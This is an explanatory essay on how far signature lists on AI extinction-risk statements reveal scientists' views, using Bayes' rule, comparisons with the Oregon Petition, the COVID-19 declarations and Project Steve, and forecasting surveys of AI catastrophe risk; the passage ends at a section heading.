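Zvi was worried about AI all along, but whether he signed a statement depended on its wording. He refused to sign the pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed, but gladly signed the extinction statement. He later decided the pause letter had done harm, because opponents used it to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023. He places the 2025 statement between the other two, since it goes beyond calling extinction risk a priority but would not stop ordinary AI development.

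The conditions in the 2025 statement also put off some of the people they might have been meant to win over. Dean Ball, a policy writer, objected that any workable version would need a global body with dangerous amounts of power, and that he could not see how existing research could continue until somebody had proved superintelligence safe. He added that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said never. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed because he thought the statement was "basically common sense", and who had assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. One commenter on Zvi's post had signed but had the opposite complaint. He wanted the prohibition to cover human-level AI as well, because he doubted that anyone could build that and then stop.

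## From a list of names to a share of a field

Whether someone who fears catastrophic AI risk signs a statement about it depends on invitations, colleagues and temperament as well as the statement's wording. All of these make it harder to infer what a field believes from a list of names. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows why.

### Bayes' rule for one signature

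Suppose we pick a physicist's name at random from a list of signatories and want to know how likely that physicist is to hold some belief, for example that AI could cause human extinction. Written in odds, Bayes' rule is:

P(belief | sign) / P(no belief | sign) = [P(belief) / P(no belief)] × [P(sign | belief) / P(sign | no belief)]

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds that a person who signed holds the belief. The first bracket on the right contains the odds for the whole field. If 30% of physicists hold the belief, these odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The second bracket contains the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely someone is to sign if they hold the belief than if they don't.

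A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 10 multiplies them by ten. The 2015 letter's ratio for belief in extinction risk was probably not far above 1. The extinction statement's ratio must be much higher, but nobody has measured it.

The ratio also depends on which belief we mean. For example, Bruce Schneier's signature on the extinction statement is good evidence that he feared a catastrophe, but misleading evidence that he feared extinction.

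### Two fields with the same list

Suppose two fields have 50,000 people each. In the worried field 30% of people hold the belief, and in the sceptical field 5% do. All the figures in the table are invented, and the counts that include half a signature are averages.

| | Worried field | Sceptical field |
|---|---|---|
| People who hold the belief | 15,000 (30%) | 2,500 (5%) |
| Believers who sign | 30 (0.2%) | 27.5 (1.1%) |
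| Others who sign | 7 (0.02%) | 9.5 (0.02%) |
| Names on the list | 37 | 37 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 55 |
| Share of signers who hold the belief | 81% | 74% |

On both lists, a signature is strong evidence that the signer holds the belief. In the sceptical field, a random member has a 5% chance of holding it, but a random signer has a 74% chance. The belief is six times as common in the worried field, but both lists have 37 names, so nobody could discover the difference by counting names.

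More careful counting would not help. The expected number of names is the size of the field multiplied by:

P(belief) × P(sign | belief) + P(no belief) × P(sign | no belief)

We know the number of names and can look up the size of the field. That leaves one equation with three unknowns: the share of believers, the rate at which believers sign, and the rate at which nonbelievers sign. We could solve for the share of believers if we had independent estimates of both rates, but a list doesn't contain them.

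A modest difference in publicity could produce signing rates as far apart as 1.1% and 0.2%, because people have to come across a statement before they can decide to sign it. If one in ten believers who see the statement sign it, the organisers must have reached 2% of the believers in the worried field and 11% of those in the sceptical one. One email to a well-chosen mailing list might be enough to create that gap.

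By the same arithmetic, we learn very little from a missing name. In the worried field, 30% of all people hold the belief, compared with 29.96% of those who did not sign.

### Signing rates for physicists and philosophers

For real fields, the memberships of learned societies are the obvious denominators. The American Physical Society's *About APS* puts its membership at more than 50,000. For philosophers, the American Council of Learned Societies' page *American Philosophical Association* gives an undated membership figure of 8,214. The table shows the physicists and philosophers on the Center for AI Safety's extinction list, coded by title as before, as a share of each society's membership.

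| | Signers | Society members | Signers per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and astronomy | 18 | about 50,000 | 3.6 |
| Philosophy | 23 | 8,214 | 28 |
| Physics and astronomy, US posts only | 11 | about 50,000 | 2.2 |
| Philosophy, US posts only | 13 | 8,214 | 16 |

Philosophers signed at nearly eight times the rate of physicists, or about seven times if we count only people with posts in the United States. These rates are rough because signers may not belong to either society, and the physicists' society also has members abroad.

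A bigger problem is that all 41 signers are professors of some rank, whereas the physicists' society also includes students, people in industry and national laboratories, and even some people who join for a single meeting. In the American Physical Society's 2013 report *APS Membership Stands at 49,653; Students, Foreign Members Increase*, the director of membership partly attributed that year's small fall in membership to an unusually popular meeting in Boston the year before, because some of the extra attendees had probably joined only for the year.

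If, say, only 10,000 members were professors at American universities, the US rate for physicists would be 11 per 10,000, much closer to the philosophers' 16. The philosophers' rate would also rise if we counted only professors, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the gap in the table.

Even an exact count of the people in each field would give only the share who signed. We could conclude that 3.6 in 10,000 physicists believe in extinction risk only if every believer signed and nobody else did. If only believers signed, but just one in a thousand of them did, then 36% of physicists would believe in the risk. The same assumptions would give an impossible 280% for philosophers. So philosophers who believe in the risk must have signed at a higher rate than one in a thousand, unless many of the philosophers who signed don't believe in it.

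Philosophers probably had more chances to sign, since some of them already knew the organisers. For comparison, *Going Beyond Research*, which presents results from a large survey of scientists, reports that climate researchers do considerably more climate advocacy and activism than scientists in other fields, but that the difference is significantly smaller for major changes to their own way of life. Ranking disciplines by their public advocacy would therefore probably exaggerate how much they differ in private concern. The eightfold gap between philosophers and physicists may exaggerate their difference in concern in the same way.

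### Why people sign or stay out

People can only sign a statement they have seen, and research on public petitions suggests that early publicity matters a great deal. Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013), in *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, tracked petitions on a British government website hour by hour. More than 99% never reached the 10,000 signatures needed for an official response, and a petition's fate was "virtually set" after 24 hours. The public can hardly form an opinion on an issue in a day, so the totals must depend partly on who spread the link and how fast.

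*Petition Growth and Success Rates* (2013), a study of an earlier British petition site, suggests that visitors may also respond to the number of people who have already signed, much as early donors to a charity set a precedent for later ones. The names already on the pause letter influenced at least one of its signers.

Many people with a strong belief do nothing public about it. Dablander and colleagues analysed answers from 9,220 scientists in 115 countries for *Climate change engagement of scientists*. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Scientists and climate change* (2024), 29% already took part in climate advocacy, 23% had joined a legal protest and 10% had engaged in civil disobedience, while about half said they were willing to do some of these things in future. To explain the gap, Dablander and colleagues suggest that scientists first have to become willing, by overcoming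 barriers such as doubt that the action works or fear of losing credibility. They then need time, an opportunity and contact with a group that organises such action.

A physicist who agrees with the extinction statement could drop out at either step. Lack of time probably matters less for signing a statement than for joining a protest, but lack of opportunity could matter just as much if the organisers write mainly to people they know.

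Organisers also want names that will impress readers, so they tend to approach senior people, who have less to lose by signing. Of the 18 physicists and astronomers on the extinction list, 13 are full or emeritus professors. Signers of economists' letters also tend to be senior. In early 2014, more than 600 economists signed a letter for a higher US minimum wage, and more than 500 signed another against it. O’Neill (2015), in *Divided opinion on the Fair Minimum Wage Act of 2013*, found that the American academics on the two lists had received their doctorates an average of 30 years earlier.

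O'Neill's 943 academics split 56% to 44% in favour of the increase. Both sides had a letter to sign, but O'Neill warns that the results may not apply to economists in general if people with stronger attitudes were more likely to sign. Two opposing lists are better evidence of the profession's view than one, but they still leave out the economists who signed neither.

Trust in the organiser probably matters too. A think tank, the Economic Policy Institute, started the letter in favour of the increase, and the National Restaurant Association, whose members pay many low-wage workers, started the one against. Hedengren, Klein and Milton's *Economist Petitions* covers 35 petitions by American economists, with 10,792 signatures from 6,030 people. Almost all the active signers leaned heavily towards either free-market or interventionist petitions. They may have had consistent principles, but economists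 may also be more willing to sign what their own side sends them. Some of the pause letter's critics clearly distrusted the people behind it.

Other people dislike petitions whatever the cause. *Economists' petitions* (2010), a Marginal Revolution post written when the same three economists began their project, says that its author has signed once or twice but generally doesn't like to, partly because "I don't understand the game I am playing". Some scientists think that campaigning conflicts with their job. *Between Two Worlds*, based on a survey of 329 natural and social scientists in 41 countries, reports that those who saw activism as compatible with being a scientist were significantly more likely to take part in environmental action. Someone who is very afraid of AI could refuse to sign for either reason.

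A single phrase, such as "global priority", can also put off people who agree with the rest of a statement. When people do sign, it can be hard to tell whether they care more about the statement's facts or its recommendation. In 2006 more than 650 people signed a statement in favour of raising the minimum wage, and *Reasons for Supporting the Minimum Wage* reports the answers of the 95 who agreed to explain why they signed. Several of these answers, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Why do (some) economists support the minimum wage?* (2007), cite fairness or "economic justice". These are good reasons to sign, but someone reading a list of economists might have expected a professional judgement about jobs and wages.

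Finally, some people sign because somebody asks them to. *Compliance*, a chapter of a Macmillan psychology textbook, describes an experiment by Burger and Caldwell in which another participant asked people to sign a petition about homelessness. Of those who signed, 51% later agreed to spend a Saturday afternoon sorting food donations, compared with 32% of people who had not been asked to sign. The chapter attributes the difference to how signers came to see themselves. If signing a statement on AI risk has a similar effect, a signer's later speeches and signatures partly result from the first signature and are not fully independent evidence of belief.

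### Hidden and pretended beliefs

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" in 1987 for misrepresenting one's preferences because of perceived public pressure. His account applies most naturally to politics, where an unpopular policy can look popular because its opponents keep quiet, but it also fits a scientist deciding whether to sign a statement. It does not cover everyone who doesn't sign, because a person who never saw the statement, or who never signs anything, has not misrepresented any belief.

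Pressure from colleagues could make a list too short or too long. A physicist who fears extinction from AI may not sign because the rest of the department thinks the idea is science fiction, which lowers P(sign | belief). Another physicist, who thinks the idea is silly, may sign because a senior colleague forwarded the statement and refusing would be awkward, which raises P(sign | no belief).

Suppose fear of ridicule halves the share of believers who sign in the worried field, from 0.2% to 0.1%. The list then has 22 names instead of 37. An analyst who assumed the original signing rates would conclude that about 13% of the field hold the belief, when the true figure is 30%. Suppose instead that there is no fear, but requests that are awkward to refuse double the share of non-believers who sign, from 0.02% to 0.04%. The list then has 44 names, and the same analyst would conclude that the figure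 is 38%.

Both kinds of pressure also make the signatures weaker evidence of what the signers believe. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 5 in each case, so the share of signers who hold the belief falls from 81% to 68%.

People who think AI risk is serious often stress that some scientists share the concern but didn't sign, while critics of the statements often stress that some signed because it was fashionable. Either could be right about a particular field, and both could happen in the same department. Unless we know which effect is larger, we can't say whether to adjust a count of signatures up or down.

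### The case for signatures

Despite these problems, signatures have advantages over other evidence. Everyone who signs a statement responds to the same words, and we know who they are, at least when the organiser has checked. Anyone can ask them what they meant, as the MIT students did with the pause letter, and a signer who regrets signing has to say so openly, as Schneier did. Because the signers had given their names, O'Neill could find the sex, field and year of doctorate of more than 70% of them from public sources and study how economists' views varied with their specialism. An anonymous survey would have allowed this only if it had asked for the same details.

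The strongest argument for treating signatures as evidence of belief is that signing can damage a person's reputation. People who don't believe a statement have little reason to take that risk, so it should deter them more than it deters believers. Suppose that in the worried field the risk halves the share of believers who sign, to 0.1%, and cuts the share of nonbelievers who sign by nine-tenths, to 0.002%. The list shrinks from 37 names to about 16, and about 96% of the signers hold the belief. Each signature is then much better evidence of what the signer believes, but the number of signatures falls even further below the number of believers.

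Signing the extinction statement may well have harmed the first AI researchers who did so, but scientists outside machine learning probably risked much less. Most of the physicists who signed also held secure positions. The philosophers are a better test, because seven of the 23 were assistant professors, who usually don't yet have tenure. One of the seven was retired, but the other six had careers to protect, as did three assistant professors of physics. They apparently did not expect signing to do them much harm. We don't know how many other junior academics saw the statement and decided that signing was too risky. For a young philosopher who writes about AI, signing might even have been useful.

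Climate scientists have argued for longer about whether speaking out harms them, and the evidence is mixed. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 of them and heard worries that advocacy could compromise scientific impartiality and invite accusations of bias, although some thought they had a duty to warn the public. But earlier surveys that Messling and colleagues review found that advocacy did not inherently undermine climate scientists' credibility.

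Scientists seem unsure whether protesting harms their credibility. In the survey by Dablander and colleagues, 35% thought that legal protest did not reduce scientists' credibility and 42% did not know, according to Green Queen's *Four in 10 Scientists Don't Eat Meat Out of Climate Change Concerns*. But many are willing to be controversial in public. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) found substantial political discussion in the posts of 98,000 scientists on Twitter between 2016 and 2022. Joining a protest or arguing about politics online is probably riskier than signing a single sentence about AI.

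Some open letters do carry a serious risk for those who sign. In spring 2025, when members of the US National Academies published an open letter criticising the Trump administration, the climate scientist Ben Santer told Scientific American that there were "risks associated with using your voice" in the United States. There is no sign that physicists or philosophers who signed the extinction statement in 2023 faced anything similar, so fear probably does not explain why so few physicists are on the list. More likely, most never received an invitation or did not care enough to respond.

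## Signature lists in disputes over climate, COVID-19 and evolution

For most disciplines there is no good survey to check the AI lists against. Scientists have also signed public statements about climate change, COVID-19 and evolution, and we have other evidence of what scientists think about these subjects. We can use it to see how far wrong someone would have gone by trusting the signatures.

### The Oregon Petition

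The Oregon Petition, officially the Global Warming Petition Project, is probably the best-known list of scientists who reject mainstream climate science. Arthur Robinson, who runs a small private organisation called the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, circulated it in 1998 and again in 2007. It urges the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, and any similar proposals. It also states that there is "no convincing scientific evidence" that human emissions are causing "catastrophic heating" or will do so in the foreseeable future, and it claims that extra carbon dioxide is good for plants and animals.

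Someone could agree with much of this and still believe that people are warming the planet. A chemist who accepted the warming but doubted it would be catastrophic, or who just disliked the treaty, could have signed.

Signers needed only a bachelor's degree in a science-related subject, according to Snopes. The website Skeptical Science reports that the organisers' list of appropriate subjects included astronomy and astrophysics as well as climatology. By October 2016 the petition had 31,487 names, and about 40% of these people had no degree above a bachelor's. The organisers give this breakdown by field:

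| Field | Signers |
|---|---|
| Engineering and general science | 10,102 |
| Physics and aerospace | 5,812 |
| Chemistry | 4,822 |
| Atmospheric, environmental and earth sciences | 3,805 |
| Medicine | 3,046 |
| Biochemistry, biology and agriculture | 2,965 |
| Computing and mathematics | 935 |
| Total | 31,487 |

Only 39 of the signers, about one in 800, are listed as climatologists.

Robinson's recruiting methods may also have inflated the total. His mailing included a cover letter from Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and an article laid out like a paper in the Academy's journal. Some recipients may have signed believing the Academy was involved, before it publicly dissociated itself from the petition. Pranksters also added the names of Charles Darwin and one of the Spice Girls, as somebody later added Xi Jinping's name to the pause letter.

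In 2001 Scientific American took a random sample of 30 of the roughly 1,400 signers who then claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science, and was able to identify 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six said they would no longer sign it, three didn't remember it, five never replied and one had died. Only three of the eleven were climate researchers or had other relevant expertise. The magazine estimated that about 200 climate researchers supported the petition, but an estimate from so few people could easily be wrong by half.

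In *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Doran and Zimmerman (2009) surveyed earth scientists directly. They invited 10,257 people and 3,146 replied, of whom 82% said human activity was a significant cause of changing global temperatures. Among the 77 active climate specialists who answered that question, 75 agreed. Only 47% of economic geologists, who study deposits of useful minerals and fuels, agreed.

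Two dissenters among 77 climate specialists is 2.6%. In a profession of 2,000 people, the same share would be 52, more than the 39 climatologists on the petition. A petition with over 31,000 names is therefore compatible with near-unanimity among climate specialists. The survey has weaknesses, since most people invited didn't reply and it included few climate specialists. Its questions also didn't cover catastrophe or the Kyoto Protocol, so a few people could consistently have agreed with both the majority answer and the petition.

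Critics have also divided the number of signers by the number of people eligible to sign. Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project* counts 10.6 million Americans who had earned a suitable degree since 1970–71, which makes the signers about 0.3% of those eligible. Scholars and Rogues' *Federal employment data also shows OISM’s climate change-denying Petition Project* (2015) divides by the number of people employed in the petition's fields in 2013 and gets 0.44%.

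These figures are a fair reply to the claim that 31,487 is a large share of scientists. But they don't show that the scientists who didn't sign disagree with the petition, just as we can't assume that the physicists who didn't sign the extinction statement disagree with it. The good evidence against the petition comes from surveys of climate scientists.

### Sorting climate researchers by what they signed

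In *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, Anderegg and colleagues (2010) tried to learn more from signatures by combining them with publication records. They divided 1,372 climate researchers into two groups. The 903 they called convinced had contributed to the physical science volume of the 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or signed a statement supporting the mainstream view. The 472 they called unconvinced had signed statements dissenting from the IPCC's conclusions. Three people were in both groups.

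Anderegg and colleagues then counted each person's climate publications and dropped everyone with fewer than 20. This removed about four-fifths of the unconvinced group but less than a tenth of the convinced group. The unconvinced were 2% of the 50 researchers with the most climate publications, 3% of the top 100 and 2.5% of the top 200. They concluded that 97–98% of the most active climate researchers supported the IPCC's main conclusions about human-caused warming.

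The sorting is open to serious objections. Co-author Jim Prall's web page *Links to source documents* lists the sources for the convinced group: the IPCC volume, the Bali Climate Declaration, with 212 signers, two letters from members of a Canadian meteorological society, and a complaint by 37 people about inaccuracies in a television film, *The Great Global Warming Swindle*. A scientist could object to errors in a film without endorsing everything in an IPCC report.

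The IPCC contributors' beliefs are harder to infer, because they didn't have to sign a statement of belief. An expert on ice cores could contribute to the report without having a firm view on how much of the recent warming people had caused. Prall argues that it is "only reasonable" to place IPCC authors in the mainstream. He is probably right about most of them, since someone who thought the whole exercise was wrong would have had little reason to help. But three people were in both groups, so the assumption sometimes fails.

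The IPCC also looks for active researchers, so the convinced group was bound to have published a lot. The study left out people who neither contributed to the report nor signed anything, so the 97–98% is a share of the researchers it could classify. That figure deserves some trust mainly because Doran and Zimmerman got nearly the same one in a survey.

A later comparison had a similar problem. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, published in 2019, matched 386 climate contrarians to a database of climate research and found publications by only 224 of them. The 224 most-cited climate scientists had published 3.8 times as many articles as those 224 contrarians. But the scientists were selected for their high citation totals, as the paper's *Addendum* confirms, so we would expect them to have published more. The 162 contrarians with no publications in the database are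 better evidence of a difference in expertise.

Comparing the lengths of the rival lists would have given the wrong idea of which side more scientists supported. Prall's *Cato09 authors table* mentions a 2009 statement reaffirming mainstream climate science that 1,700 British scientists signed. The Oregon Petition has more than 18 times as many signatures, mostly because Robinson accepted anyone with a suitable degree and spent years collecting names.

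### The two COVID-19 declarations

In October 2020, before any vaccine was widely available, scientists published two opposing statements on how to handle the pandemic. The Great Barrington Declaration recommended "focused protection" for people at high risk and a return to near-normal life for everyone else. It said populations would eventually reach herd immunity, which it defined as the point where the rate of new infections is stable. The John Snow Memorandum, published as a letter in *The Lancet*, replied that nobody could reliably protect the vulnerable this way and that aiming for herd immunity through infection was unethical.

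In April 2021 the Declaration's organisers claimed on its website that 764,172 members of the public, 41,895 medical practitioners and 13,796 medical and public health scientists had signed it, while the Memorandum's site listed 3,600 names. But the Declaration's organisers gave names and affiliations for only 443 of the scientists, so outsiders couldn't check the rest.

John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist known for his criticism of weak research methods, compared the signatories in a 2022 *BMJ Open* article, *Citation impact and social media visibility*, to test the common claim that the Declaration was a minority view among experts. He mainly examined the original signatories of each document. He called scientists "top-cited" if they were in roughly the top 2% of their field, and measured social media presence by Twitter followers.

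| Original signatories | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 47 | 34 |
| Top-cited over their career | 20 (43%) | 11 (32%) |
| Top-cited in 2019 | 19 (40%) | 14 (41%) |
| Top-cited on either measure | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Had a personal Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 | 34 |
| Median Twitter followers, April 2021 | 0 | 31,600 |
| Over 50,000 followers, April 2021 | 3 | 10 |

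None of the differences in citations was statistically significant. Ioannidis also drew a random sample of 30 people from each document's longer list of signatories, and found five top-cited scientists in the Declaration's sample and three in the Memorandum's. He concluded that the Declaration was "clearly not a fringe minority report" and that the Memorandum's much larger Twitter following might have made it look like the dominant view.

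He also calculated each prominent signatory's "Kardashian index", which compares a scientist's fame with their citations:

K = F / (43.3 × C^0.32)

The Kardashian index divides a scientist's number of Twitter followers by the number expected from their citations. A scientist with 10,000 citations should have about 825 followers. An index above 5 makes someone a "Science Kardashian", which for this scientist would take just over 4,000 followers. Signatories with more than 50,000 followers scored between 363 and 2,569, though Ioannidis admitted that the old threshold made little sense after Twitter's growth.

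The surgeon David Gorski, who blogs as Orac, complained in *John Ioannidis vs. the “science Kardashian”* (2022) that neither Ioannidis nor the journal's reviewers seemed to have noticed that the index began as a joke. He also reproduced a reader's response to the journal showing that Twitter gave a one-sided picture of the two statements' social media presence. Facebook users had shared the Declaration's website more than 700,000 times and the Memorandum's about 10,000 times, a ratio of 70 to 1 (the reader mistakenly wrote 700 to 1).

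The statistician Andrew Gelman made the most important objection in *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* (2022), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. He pointed out that Ioannidis had measured the expertise of the people who signed, which "does not at all address" what most experts thought. If 95% of epidemiologists had opposed the Declaration, its organisers could still have found 21 highly cited supporters among the other 5% and in neighbouring fields. Gelman first read the article as satire about measures of expertise, but his commenters persuaded him that Ioannidis was at least partly serious.

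Gelman also quotes some less convincing responses. Gavin Yamey and Joseph Bak-Coleman thought Ioannidis should have sought ethical approval before publishing an analysis of named scientists. Gelman disagreed, because the information was public and people who publish should expect criticism. Michael Rigby made the stronger objection that neither citations nor Twitter activity measures scientific quality.

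Ioannidis himself gave some of the best arguments against his conclusion. He wrote in the article that the vast majority of the most influential scientists had signed neither document, and that the number and standing of signatories could not show which document was correct. Days before the Declaration came out, he had warned in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* (Ioannidis, 2020) against using petitions to settle scientific questions at all. He cited an earlier survey of people who had signed a call to abandon "statistical significance". Several had not read it before it was published, many disagreed with some of its points, and most had recently used methods that it condemned. Signing a statement one partly rejects, as Moshe Vardi and Bruce Schneier did with statements on AI, therefore seems to be common. Ioannidis also worried that junior researchers would feel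 obliged to sign whatever their heads of department supported.

*Pandemic preparedness systems and diverging COVID-19 responses within similar public health regimes*, which surveyed experts in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, comes closer to measuring what experts thought. It reports widespread support for measures to suppress the virus, and a smaller group that supported focused protection. The result suggests that the Declaration had real support among experts but was a minority view, although three Nordic countries can't represent the whole world. Ioannidis's figures are consistent with that, although he presented them as evidence against it.

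### The Darwinism list and Project Steve

In 2001 the Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle that promotes intelligent design, published "A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism". Its signers were sceptical that random mutation and natural selection could account for the complexity of life, and wanted scientists to examine the evidence carefully. The wording is mild enough that a biologist could have agreed with it because they thought other processes, such as chance changes in how common a gene is, also played a large part in evolution.

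The National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, responded in 2003 with a parody called Project Steve. It collected signatures only from scientists named Steven, Stephen or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban, in honour of the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. The signatories agreed that there was "no serious scientific doubt" that evolution had occurred or that natural selection was a major mechanism of it, and that schools should not teach intelligent design as science. The organisers had 100 signatures in about ten days, sooner than they expected. By August 2026 they had 1,514, about 54% of them from biologists.

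About 1% of scientists have a name that qualifies. If scientists with other names had been just as willing to sign and just as likely to hear about the project, a list open to everyone would have had about 151,400 names:

1,514 / 0.01 = 151,400

This estimate is probably too high, because some Steves must have signed for the joke, but the organisers didn't need an exact figure to make their point. By April 2007, 800 Steves had signed, while the Discovery Institute's list had about 700 names in total. Scientists named Steve, who make up 1% of all scientists, had produced the longer list, so an opinion held by only 1% of scientists could produce one just as long.

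Both lists gave names, so the number of Steves on each could also be compared. In July 2007 the Discovery Institute's list had eight Steves. Multiplying by 100 gives 800 people, not far from the list's actual length, so the 1% figure seems about right. Project Steve had 800 Steves, which suggests that about 99% of scientists accepted evolution, provided that the two sides recruited Steves equally well. That is a large assumption, because a biologist probably risked more by signing the Discovery Institute's statement than by joining Project Steve.

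Surveys gave a similar but less lopsided answer. In 2009 the Pew Research Center found that 97% of scientists said living things had evolved over time, and about 87% said this happened through natural processes. The Steve comparison, which suggested that about 1% of scientists dissented, was therefore close on whether evolution happened. It would have been misleading about natural processes, because about 13% of scientists didn't choose that answer. Many of that 13% may have believed that God guided evolution and seen no reason to sign either statement.

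William Dembski, a fellow of the Discovery Institute, replied that nobody had doubted that most scientists accepted a naturalistic account of evolution. He thought the interesting question was whether any serious scientists rejected it. A list can show this if the people on it are real and qualified. But R. Joe Brandon, an archaeologist, noticed in 2005 that only about 80 of the dissenters had expertise relevant to evolution. He started an opposing petition, which 7,733 scientists signed in four days.

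### Is there a counter-list on AI risk?

Project Steve was informative mainly because the organisers restricted it to people named Steve, whose share of the profession they could estimate. Most of its signers also worked in biology, they endorsed an explicit claim, and anyone could count the Steves on the opposing list. The Oregon Petition had a vague text, few climatologists among its signers and no opposing list with the same eligibility rules. The COVID-19 statements opposed each other, but the Great Barrington Declaration accepted signatures from the general public and its organisers kept most of the scientists' names private.

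Nobody seems to have published a comparable counter-list on AI risk. The nearest equivalent is the BCS letter against the doomsday predictions. More than 1,300 people signed it, nearly twice as many as signed the extinction statement. But BCS represents people who work in computing, so its letter provides very little evidence about what physicists, biologists or doctors believe. The letter also praised AI's benefits, which some signers of the extinction statement would have done too.

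In October 2023 Mozilla published a statement arguing for openness in AI development, which Yann LeCun and other critics of the extinction warnings signed. It didn't deny that AI could cause extinction, so a person could sign both it and the extinction statement. A physicist who thinks the extinction statement is wrong has no opposing list to sign.

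## What anonymous surveys find

Most of the well-known anonymous surveys about catastrophic AI risk went to people who work on AI. One exception, a 2022 forecasting tournament, also included experts on other threats to humanity, so it comes closest to showing what scientists outside machine learning believe.

### A tournament for experts from several fields

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts on subjects relevant to humanity's survival and 80 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of predicting short-term events. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, gives climatologists and nuclear policy experts as examples of the experts who took part. Participants made forecasts about nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI, argued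 in teams and competed for cash prizes. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to agreed estimates, but the two groups still disagreed on most risks.

The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. These figures cover extinction from any cause, so the median estimates for AI alone were no higher. Someone with either estimate could still have signed the extinction statement, which came out seven months after the tournament ended.

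A typical scientist outside machine learning would probably have given a different figure from the experts' 6%. The organisers wanted people who already worked on threats to humanity, and a climatologist who studies the collapse of civilisation may think about AI differently from one who studies cloud formation. Participants also had to be willing to spend a lot of time on forecasting. The 89 experts were spread over several subjects, with few in each, so two or three people with unusual views could noticeably change the median for a single discipline.

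The tournament also took place before the release of ChatGPT, and its participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later checked 38 questions whose answers were by then known, and found that the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. On a test of competition mathematics, the experts had given a 21.4% chance to the result that language models achieved, and the superforecasters had given it 9.3%. On a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the figures were 25% and 7.2%. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk somewhat less, though they could have misjudged how quickly models would pass exams and still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

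The institute later brought together 22 people, chosen because they strongly disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Because the participants were chosen for their disagreement, the result can't be used to estimate how common either view is. But it does show that two well-informed people who could, in principle, endorse the same sentence about making the risk a priority can still differ widely on how large the risk is.

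### The institute's expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Ten percent is roughly 800 million people today, far more than COVID-19 killed but well short of extinction.

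For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for separate estimates for two possible futures. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Catastrophe caused by AI before the end of | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
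|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The overall probability implied by these answers depends on how likely each future is. If the two were equally likely and nothing in between were possible, it would be about 6% by 2100. The median expert also thought AI would account for about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe this large after rapid progress, and roughly 30% after slow progress. On that view, AI belongs in either future alongside pandemics and nuclear war, the other risks named in the extinction statement.

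Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous, because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting before a disaster that large could happen.

The institute also asked about much smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. In 2022 the superforecasters had been much less worried about extinction than the experts were, but they were slightly more worried about these smaller disasters. People can be confident that AI will cause serious harm and still doubt that it will cause a global catastrophe.

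A different group of experts gave higher estimates for the near future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, researchers question the same people over several rounds, normally showing them the group's answers between rounds so they can reconsider. The experts rated 24 risks, including dangerous capabilities, environmental harm and unemployment. They thought 18 of these each had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. With practical precautions, the number fell to five.

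This study sets a lower bar for "catastrophic" harm than the extinction statement's "extinction". Its definition covers more than a million deaths, but also losses of more than $100 billion with no deaths. Ordinary crime could cause losses on that scale. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median expert on the institute's panel expected about $70 billion in 2031 alone if AI progressed rapidly.

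Even with this low threshold, the two groups of experts are hard to reconcile. The institute's panel thought that if AI did cause one of the smaller disasters by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Together with the 62%, that implies a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. If the Delphi study's 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability that at least one would turn into a catastrophe by 2030 would be:

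1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

The risks aren't independent, since one very capable system could cause several kinds of harm at once, so the true combined figure could be far lower. The Delphi experts may also have counted damage that builds up slowly rather than in a single event. Still, experts' answers evidently depend heavily on who they are and what they think they are being asked.

### Machine learning researchers

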